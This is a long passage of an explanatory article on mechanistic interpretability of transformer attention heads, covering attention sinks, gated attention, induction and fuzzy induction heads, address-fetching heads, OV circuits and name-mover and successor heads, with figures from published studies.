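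Barbero and colleagues suggest that models may need so many inactive heads because every attention layer averages information across positions, and repeated averaging can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. A sink slows this down. If it takes 0.8 of the weight in each of three layers, the combined weight of all routes that pass between ordinary tokens in every layer is at most 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

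One test of this in Gemma 7B changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other positions. It spread much further without the start marker. However, removing the marker can break a model in other ways. In a small model trained with a marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could be partly due to the model malfunctioning.

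The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the prediction about size, but larger models may instead have more sinks because they have more heads that aren't useful on a given text. To test the effect of text length, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens, divided into texts of different lengths. Sinks were nearly absent in models trained on 128-token texts and common in models trained on much longer ones.

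In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, sinks appeared in 42.1% of heads when training texts had at most 256 tokens and in 46.0% when they had at most 4,096. Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards reduced the share to 13.0% without changing perplexity. If long texts created the need for a brake, this training should have strengthened the sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by absorbing weight that would otherwise go to distant ones. The two studies used models of very different sizes, so the effect of text length remains unsettled.

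### Active suppression

Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute the idea that the sink is passive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), while the other tokens' value vectors tend to align with one another (cosine about 0.2).

Because of this agreement, the contributions of many tokens with tiny weights can add up. If 100 tokens share a tenth of the weight equally and their value vectors have length 1, the weighted sum has length 0.010 when the vectors are all at right angles, and 0.046 when every pair has a cosine of 0.2. On the suppression account, the sink's value vector points the opposite way and cancels some of this unwanted sum.

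The researchers tested the idea by shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, though shrinking it should have made little difference if the first token were a purely passive sink. With the vector at zero, the heads with the smallest outputs all wrote in roughly the direction that the other tokens share.

They also found that a head's output is smallest when the sink's weight is somewhat below 1, and treat this as evidence of suppression. Their formula for the output's length is approximately

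√(α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

where α is the sink's weight, s is the length of its value vector, κ is the length of the other tokens' average vector, and γ is the dot product of the two vectors. With s = 0.2, κ = 1 and a cosine of −0.2, the length falls to 0.185 at a weight of 0.93, compared with 0.2 at a weight of 1. But if the two vectors are at right angles, the minimum is 0.196 at a weight of 0.96. A minimum below 1 therefore doesn't require opposed vectors, and in this example the opposition makes only a small difference.

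The shrinking experiment is better evidence, but its result has another possible explanation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that sink tokens add almost the same vector at every position, so they act like a bias term. Later layers may depend on that vector, so removing it could hurt predictions even if it suppressed nothing. Rotating the vector while keeping its length would help distinguish the two explanations.

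### Whether the accounts conflict

The off-switch and brake explanations are compatible, because a head that adds nothing to the residual stream also mixes no information between tokens. The first describes what an individual head does, and the second gives a reason why training would favour it. Active suppression conflicts only with the strict claim that the sink's value vector is irrelevant. A head's output can be small partly because that vector is short and partly because it cancels some of the contribution from other tokens.

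Experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that models don't need the cancellation. Their small models did equally well with a sink whose value vector was zero, which cannot cancel anything. A standard model may still come to rely on the cancellation, because its first token always has some value vector that training can put to use.

Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in DINOv2, an image-processing model. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and wrote nearly the same thing at every position, which the researchers call broadcasting. The two kinds looked alike in an attention map.

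Broadcasting from the first token would be more limited in a language model than in DINOv2. DINOv2 attends in all directions, so a sink there can gather information from the whole image. The first token of a text receives nothing from the tokens after it, so the vector it broadcasts can depend only on that token. Sinks later in the text, such as full stops, can gather information from the tokens before them.

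### Gates on head outputs

If heads use sinks to turn themselves off, giving them a proper off switch should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this at Alibaba's Qwen team. Their gate multiplies each entry of the context vector by a number between 0 and 1:

gated z_i = z_i ⊙ sigmoid(x_i W_g)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and W_g is a learned matrix. The gate depends on the stream at the receiving position, so a head can write a lot at one token and nothing at the next. The team compared designs in models trained on 400 billion tokens. These models have 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token.

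| Design | Attention on first token | Typical largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Gate on each entry of the context vector | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate with the same setting for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
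| Gate restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The gates that failed to remove the sink are also informative. A gate that cannot go below 0.5 cannot turn a head off, and with this gate the sinks stayed. A gate with a fixed setting cannot turn a head off for only some tokens, and most of the sink remained. Gates on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink. These gates depend on the token that sends the information, so they cannot adjust to the position that receives it.

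Sun and colleagues got similar results in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates that depended on the current stream cut the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to 4.5% when applied to each entry and to 6.4% when applied to each head. Fixed gates left the share above 41%. Perplexity barely changed, so models can lose most of their sinks and still predict text about as well.

The better scores in the Qwen study are not necessarily due to the loss of sinks, because a gate restricted to between 0.5 and 1 also improved perplexity and MMLU while leaving the sinks in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute things that the value and output matrices cannot on their own. Extra parameters explain less of the gain, because using the same number for additional query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

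Gating helped most on long texts. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3.5 trillion tokens, then adjusted their rotary encodings to extend the context length to 128,000 tokens. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the gated model scored 58.82 at that length and the ungated one 31.65. Before this last extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal, at 79.77 and 79.50. The team suspects that sinks adapt poorly when the rotary encoding changes.

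These results support the off-switch account, but they don't count against the brake account, since a closed gate also stops mixing. They undermine the stronger suggestion by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gates removed the no-op sinks but increased broadcasting, so an off switch doesn't replace everything sinks can do.

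### Learned sink terms

Another design lets the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) recounts, Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned term:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

Each head has its own number b. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards b's share of the attention and does not rescale the rest. If b is 8 and ten tokens each score 0, the weights on those tokens sum to 0.003, so the head writes almost nothing and does not need a real token as its sink.

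Adding a fixed 1 did not work well for Xiao and colleagues. They trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, and its perplexity was 29,214 when they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Perplexity fell to 19.90 when they also kept the first token, so the model still depended heavily on the start of the text. A model trained with a learned placeholder token at the start of every text reached 18.01 when the placeholder was the only early token they kept.

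The learned term in gpt-oss does not seem to have eliminated sinks either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that attention to the start marker in gpt-oss-20b rises and falls from layer to layer. This may be because the model alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that can attend only to nearby tokens. The paper suggests that the model still uses massive activations at the start marker to add a constant vector, which the learned term cannot do because it has no value vector.

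This is harder to explain if sinks are only off switches. The extra key that Gu and colleagues tested also had a value of zero, yet it absorbed the sinks completely. But that key's score could vary with the query, whereas b is the same for every token, and the models also differ greatly in size and training. *Affine-Scaled Attention* mentions reports that the learned term made gpt-oss training more stable, but these reports are much weaker evidence than the Qwen team's side-by-side comparisons.

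### Reading an attention map

In a standard model's attention map, a bright column at the first token usually means that many heads are adding little at the positions that attend heavily to it. It doesn't mean that the first word is important to the text. A low weight on the first token often shows where a head has become active.

Hiding the first token's column and rescaling the other weights can therefore mislead. In the example with ten tokens, the rescaled map would show a head drawing equally on all ten when it was writing almost nothing. Hiding the column also makes heads look less selective. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used entropy to measure how widely the weights were spread in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The average was equivalent to an equal split among about 3 tokens with the first token included, and about 14 without it.

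In gated models, by contrast, a head can be off without a bright first column in its attention map. The map can show the head concentrating on one relevant word while its gate is almost closed. In the best Qwen design, the average gate value was only 0.116, so a map that leaves out the gates omits much of what determines the strength of each head's output.

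## What is stored at the position a head reads

An attention map labels its rows and columns with tokens. But after the first layer, the residual stream at each position also holds what earlier heads and MLPs have written there, so a head that attends strongly to "Potter" may bring in information about a different word. To test the textbook claim that a head mixes the words it attends to, we need to know what earlier layers have stored at those words' positions.

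### Three kinds of composition

Composition means that one head reads what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds, according to which of the later head's vectors the earlier output feeds into.

| Kind | Vector affected | What changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | Query at the current position | Where it attends |
| K-composition | Key at a position it can attend to | Where it attends |
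| V-composition | Value at a position it can attend to | What it passes on |

V-composition is the easiest to write down. Leave out normalisation and the MLPs, and let e_k be the first layer's input at position k. Suppose a first-layer head at position j gives weight β_jk to position k, and let U be the product of its value and output matrices. If a later head at position i gives weight α_ij to position j, its output includes the term

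α_ij β_jk e_k U W_OV

where W_OV is the later head's own product W_V W_O. This product is the core of the OV circuit, the part of a head that determines what it writes once it attends to a position. If α_ij is 0.9 and β_jk is 0.8, the token at position k reaches position i with a weight of 0.72, even if the later head gives position k no attention.

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Two heads that each attend to the previous token would together act like one head that attends two tokens back, which may be why single heads that do this are rare. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could combine this way. In a two-layer model without MLPs, removing all V-composition barely changed the loss, though Elhage and colleagues suspect it matters more in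 larger models.

K-composition changes where the later head attends. It adds the term

β_jk e_i W_QK (e_k U)ᵀ / √d

to the score for position j, so the token at position k can raise or lower the attention that position j receives. Q-composition has the same kind of effect through the query. Neither is equivalent to adding another first-layer head, because a first-layer head's score for a position depends only on the two positions it compares.

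### How induction works

Induction heads rely on composition. For example, in the text "Harry Potter smiled. Harry", where each word and the full stop is one token, the likely next token is "Potter".

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes down which token it found there.

| Position | Token | Written there by the previous-token head | Matches the query "Harry"? |
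|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harry | Nothing useful | No |
| 2 | Potter | "preceded by Harry" | Yes |
| 3 | smiled | "preceded by Potter" | No |
| 4 | . | "preceded by smiled" | No |
| 5 | Harry | "preceded by a full stop" | No |

In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 5 comes from the current token, "Harry". It matches the key at position 2, which encodes that the preceding token was "Harry", so position 2 gets most of the attention. The OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit for "Potter". If there is no earlier "Harry", the head attends to the first token and writes little to the residual stream.

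The head uses two separate pieces of information from position 2. It attends there because the preceding token is "Harry", and what it writes depends on the token at that position, "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that the identity of the attended token hardly matters for the attention score but is essential for the output.

Neither head's attention map makes this clear. The first shows every token attending to its neighbour, and the second shows "Harry" attending to "Potter". When Elhage and colleagues repeated a sequence of random tokens three times, the same induction heads still attended to whatever had followed the current token before. The second map therefore doesn't show a learned link between a first name and a surname, though a reader could mistake it for one.

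Elhage and colleagues call induction heads an "object lesson" in how attention patterns can be both informative and misleading. They also warn that when an induction head puts nearly all its weight on one position, small changes to the keys barely change that weight. A gradient-based measure may therefore assign little importance to the first "Harry", although the match depends on it.

A one-layer model can't form an induction head, because no earlier head has written "preceded by Harry" at position 2. Olsson and colleagues tested whether this missing information was the obstacle by letting each head blend every key with the key one position earlier, in a learned proportion. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed.

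### Other ways to build an induction head

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the pair of heads as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model, but says that the mechanism is more complex in larger ones. The original two-layer model was also less simple than Elhage and colleagues first reported. They had described its only significant composition as being with a single previous-token head, but after they fixed a bug in their code, two of the induction heads also showed composition with a head that attends to the last several tokens.

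Olsson and colleagues found signs that GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream, uses a different method, Q-composition. At the second "Harry", an early head attends to the first "Harry" and copies its position in the text, 1. The induction head's query matrix shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to position 2.

Masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens and can read in both directions, need composition for both the query and the key. The hidden position contains no word from which to build a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that an earlier head writes the neighbouring token at both the hidden position and the position that holds the answer, so the query and key can match.

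Induction heads are easy to find in recent models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, show one in Qwen 3.5 0.8B that follows the repeated species name "Glenea anticepunctata". The evidence that these heads depend on previous-token heads is weaker in larger models than in tiny ones. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after ablating random heads. This fits the theory, but accuracy was so low to begin with that it could only fall slightly.

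### What the 2022 evidence showed

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. They measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Their 34 models had up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this fall grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer. A fall of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. The table shows how Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence.

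| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence came from ablations in small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models, so their case there rested mainly on timing and on examples of individual heads. They acknowledged that other kinds of composition might form in the same period and account for much of the in-context learning.

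Later experiments weakened the broad claim about large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts with ten worked examples and a new question. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples share. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while leaving the main function-vector heads intact lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads.

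On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two studies' conclusions differ largely because "in-context learning" means something different in each. Predicting the 500th token of ordinary text often involves repeating a phrase, while answering a new question from examples often doesn't.

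A training experiment also weakens the timing evidence. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model of 1 billion parameters without rewarding it for predictions that induction could supply, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens ended 66% below that of an ordinary model, and the abrupt change in training never appeared. Yet on 34 tasks that require an answer the model can't get by copying, such as naming a country's capital, the specially trained model averaged 19.5% against the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, it scored higher than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

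These results concern how much of a model's ability comes from induction. They don't contradict the mechanism found in small models. In that mechanism, a head can attend to "Potter" because the token before it is "Harry", which matters when reading an attention map.

### Fuzzy induction

Some induction heads match text that is similar rather than identical. Olsson and colleagues described a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that repeats random sequences but also follows translations, attending to the earlier foreign word that corresponds to the next word in the translation. They tested another head on lines that each followed one of four templates and ended in a label. It gave about 65% of its attention to labels from lines with the same template as the current line. The researchers couldn't trace either mechanism through the model's MLPs, but guessed that such heads apply the ordinary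 induction method to more abstract features.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept induction heads", which copy whole words instead of single tokens. Llama-2-7B, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the word is about to recur, an ordinary induction head attends to "window", the token the model should write next. A concept induction head instead attends to "ane", because earlier layers tend to gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

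Ablating concept induction heads in Llama-2-7B reduced its accuracy at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at copying. Ablating ordinary induction heads stopped it from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, the model paraphrased a passage it was supposed to repeat, turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Results were similar in two other models but less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9B. The fragment "ane" alone would be of little use for translation, so the concept induction heads must be reading more than the fragment itself at that position.

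*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) used feature attributions to examine what one fuzzy induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku matches and copies. The head is active in poetry. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" has not appeared before.

On the query side, the main feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line. On the key side, the main feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. A line break has no sound, so an earlier component must have stored information about the word "dream" there. The OV circuit works as literally as in ordinary induction: it detects a line break and promotes another one. Only the matching between query and key is approximate. An attention map shows a word attending to a blank, but not the sounds being matched.

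### A head that looks for the odd one out

Luger and colleagues also studied a middle-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mostly between places, people and teams. Its attention pattern seemed strange at first. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

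Researchers tested the pattern on 185 generated sentences that each named five cities and described them all as cities in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's cities. They call this same-set suppression.

The cause is visible in the head's queries and keys. The researchers collected queries from phrases such as "The country X" and keys from phrases such as "The city X is well known", then subtracted the mean query from the queries and the mean key from the keys. A country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a mean cosine of +0.17. The query and key matrices therefore turn a slightly positive cosine into a strongly negative one. The foreign city gets more attention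 because softmax weights depend on relative scores, and its score is near zero while those of the country's own cities are negative.

In one example that still made no sense, from a text about a trip, the head at "Ivory" (the start of "Ivory Coast") gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed that the feature pair that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a".

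The trip was to Zambia, and the text had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. If the head was responding to a mismatch between the two countries, removing the mismatch should lower the attention. The researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names:

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
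| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

They then traced the Zambia feature to an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso". Its OV circuit writes the Zambia features that the later head's keys read. This is K-composition, as in induction, but the information comes from much further back than the previous word.

The experiment strongly suggests that the word "a" has little to do with the attention it receives, since the attention weight on it fell by a factor of more than ten while the word stayed the same. But the account is incomplete. The median of 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch with Zambia can't be the whole reason for the attention from "Ivory". The researchers identified the earlier head from its attention and weights, which is weaker evidence than ablating it and seeing the attention to "a" disappear. They also say that some of the head's examples in ordinary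 text aren't about places, and that they would have to examine many others more closely to tell whether the pattern fits.

### Heads that fetch addresses

In these examples, earlier layers store facts about words, such as a neighbour, a sound or a country. They can also store addresses, which later heads use to find a word elsewhere in the text.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this in Llama-3-70B with short stories. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the prompt asks what Carla believes hers contains. The model tags each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. They found evidence that it answers in two steps:

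1. The last token of the prompt draws on the position of "coffee", which by then also holds tags for Carla and her container. What it retrieves is the tag "second drink".
2. About 20 layers later, it uses that tag to return to the same position and retrieve the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla came first and had tea, and copied the stream at its last token into the run on the first story. The model should answer "tea" if the copied vector contained that word, but if the vector contained only the tag "first drink", the model should apply the tag to the first story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Copying at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories.

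Attention to "coffee" can thus retrieve either a tag or the drink itself, depending on the layer. But these experiments replaced all or part of the residual stream, so they don't show which heads carry out each step.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar process to individual heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" At the word "star", 16 "binding heads" attend to the panel containing the star.

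To check, the researchers kept the binding heads' attention fixed but replaced the value vectors they read from the image with those from another image. The answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases, so the letter did not come from these heads. But copying the heads' outputs from a run in which the requested panel was elsewhere made the model name the letter at that location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. The binding heads supply the panel's location, and other heads later use it to read the letter.

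A separate group of "relay heads" carries the location from "star" to the colon where the answer begins. Their attention map shows the colon attending to "star", which looks like retrieval of the shape named in the question. When the researchers blocked these heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer 7.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads.

Text-only models also have heads that handle addresses. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma-2-9B prompts about boxes whose contents had been swapped. They also ran a second prompt that listed the boxes in a different order, and copied only the attention patterns of one group of heads from that run into the run on the original prompt. This raised the logit of the original prompt's object at the second prompt's answer position by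 6.79.

They also edited the queries of these heads to match a different box-and-object pair, and the pair that received the most attention changed in 47% of cases. When they made the corresponding edit to the keys as well, the figure fell to 12%, close to the 6% for a random edit. We would expect this if the heads match address tags. In Llama models, edits to the keys mattered much more than edits to the queries, so the details differ between model families.

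Models use more than addresses to retrieve facts from longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 facts, such as who loves which food, and asked about one of them. In the middle of a long list, the model's information about position was imprecise and often led to a neighbouring fact. Models also used the word in the question to find the word paired with it, and they used a direct pointer to the answer.

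For Gemma-2-2B, an account based only on position reached a similarity of 0.44 with the model's actual predictions, where 1 is identical. An account that combined all three methods reached 0.95. The vector at a position can therefore be useful both for where it is and for the words it represents.

### A weighted sum of contextual vectors

The weighted-sum identity remains exact for all these heads, but after the first layer the value vectors also contain information about other tokens. A contribution weight measures what a head took from a position but, like an attention weight, does not show which word the information came from.

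We can divide each position's term further, because the stream is itself a sum:

x_j = e_j + earlier head outputs at j + earlier MLP outputs at j

If we hold layer normalisation's scaling at its value for that text, multiplying each part by W_OV and the attention weight splits the term exactly. For the "a" in the Zambia example, one part would come from the embedding of "a" and another from the head that attended to "chikumbuso". We could then multiply attention weights, as in V-composition, to trace each head's part back to the positions it read.

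MLPs limit how fully we can divide a stored vector into contributions from separate words. An MLP is nonlinear, so when several words have affected its input, there is no unique way to divide its output among them. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP comes immediately after the first layer's heads, so this limit already applies to the vectors that second-layer heads read.

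## What a head's output does to the prediction

In the textbook description, a head's output enriches the meaning of the token that receives it. Context does change how models represent words. Cho, Yang and colleagues put each of 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and compared the word's vectors across the sentences. In Llama 3.2-1B, the vectors for specific or rare words stayed fairly stable, while those for less informative words varied more. This fits the textbook description, since a word like "he" means little without context.

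The researchers also tested which words affect each other. They ran the model on pairs such as "student, who", saved the vector it produced for "who", and used that vector in place of the usual one in a set of questions about "who". Nouns for people changed the answers about "who" more than the answers about "which".

Both experiments used the residual stream, which also contains the MLPs' outputs, so they don't show what any particular head added. A word's vector could also vary between sentences only because the likely next token differs, without containing more information about the word.

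### The OV circuit

A head that gives all its attention to position j adds x_j W_OV to the stream, where W_OV is the product of its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues made this OV circuit readable by multiplying W_OV by the embedding table E on one side and the output vectors U, which produce the logits, on the other:

E W_OV U

Each row of the result corresponds to a token the head could attend to. The entries in the row are the amounts the head would add to each next-token logit if it gave that token all its attention.

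Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Monday", with the vector (1, 0), and "Tuesday", with the vector (0, 1), and the model uses the same vectors for input and output. The table shows what three heads would do if each attended only to "Monday".

| Rows of W_OV | Added to the logit of "Monday" | Added to the logit of "Tuesday" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | Copies the attended token |
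| (0, 3) and (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | Promotes the other day |
| (−3, 0) and (0, −3) | −3 | 0 | Suppresses the attended token |

The three heads would have identical attention maps.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, the full table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search for the largest ones or calculate a summary. The table covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers. It also assumes that the attended position holds only one token's embedding. In models without MLPs, the final stream is the sum of the embeddings and the heads' outputs, so each logit splits into one term per component. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this split to study how such models choose between two names.

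A head's output also depends on where it attends, which is easier to predict for some heads than for others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares a head's output with a prediction based only on which tokens are present and how often they occur together. Heads that match identical tokens hardly deviate from this prediction, while induction heads deviate a lot because they attend to a token based on what came before it.

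### How much one head can carry

W_OV has the same rank limit as W_QK, so value space is not, in Thomas's phrase, "as rich as we like". In GPT-2 small, everything a given head writes lies within the same 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, whatever the text. Those 64 dimensions can carry more than 64 features if the features overlap, but the overlaps introduce errors.

A model can move more information by giving several heads the same attention pattern. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found this among heads that attend to the previous token. The heads read from and write to subspaces that don't overlap, so together they can pass on more of the previous token's stream than one head could.

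For some tasks, even a single head is larger than necessary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of tracking whether a text is in the first, second or third person, which requires moving very little information.

### Copying scores

In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own logit. They summarised this with the eigenvalues of the matrix E W_OV U. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue here means that some weighted mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture.

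A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. But in 10 of the model's 12 heads, the eigenvalues were mostly positive, which matched what the researchers saw when they read the largest entries.

A head can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy some tokens. For example, a two-token table with rows (3, 3.5) and (−1, −1) has eigenvalues of about 1.71 and 0.29, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the measure as strong evidence of copying on average.

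Heads can also copy part of a word's meaning. In slightly larger models, the same researchers often saw heads copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. This comes closer to enrichment than the other outputs they describe.

### Skip-trigram errors

The effect of a head in a one-layer model consists of three-token patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each pattern includes an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose probability the head changes. "Ralph", for example, is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. When the current token is "R", some heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

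In a three-token pattern such as "keep … in mind", the QK circuit handles the first two tokens, and the OV circuit handles the first and third. No part of the head handles all three together, which leads to errors. Suppose a head helps predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5 from either "in" or "at", and full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore adds 2 to both logits in either case, which wrongly raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at".

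| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2 | 2 |
| at | 2 | 2 |

The head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Changing its attention weights would not fix this, because changing a weight multiplies both numbers in a row by the same factor. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights, but did not measure how much the errors worsened predictions.

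Extra layers do not remove the limit on a single head. The value vector at "keep" can't contain information about "in" or "at", because the causal mask hides later tokens from it. But other components at the current position, such as an MLP that reads both the head's output and the current token, can correct the result. The entry-by-entry gates that Qiu and colleagues tested would also relax the limit, because they let the receiving position change the proportions of what the head writes.

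### Copying a name

In the best-known study of heads that copy, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the heads that affect the logits directly, they used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, but only along routes that don't pass through other heads.

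Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) had large positive effects. These heads, called "name movers", gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 at the final "to". The attention they gave a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much they wrote in the direction of that name's logit.

The researchers then checked whether the heads copy names in general. They took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by W_OV, and converted the result to logits. Their copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the original name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

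Other heads affect the prediction indirectly, by making the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Four "S-inhibition" heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Earlier heads have stored information there about the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence, and the S-inhibition heads copy this information to the final "to". The name movers' queries use it, which reduces their attention to "John". When the researchers replaced this signal, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

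The S-inhibition heads thus affect the prediction mainly by changing where other heads attend. A list of the tokens they promote directly would not show this.

Wang and colleagues used their account to design sentences that should cause errors in GPT-2 small. The model relies partly on "John" being the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" too. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They note that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the heads.

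### Advancing a sequence

Some heads promote a token that has not appeared in the text. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that attend to "Monday" and promote "Tuesday", or attend to "first" and promote "second". Instead of the usual token embedding, they fed the OV circuit the first MLP's output for that token, which is closer to what later heads receive.

The researchers tested heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passed the test on a token if it raised the logit of the correct successor more than that of any other token in the same sequence. They called it a successor head if it passed on more than half of the tokens. They found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

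The test is somewhat lenient, because a head that attends to "Monday" passes if it boosts "Tuesday" more than the other six days, even if an unrelated word gets a larger boost.

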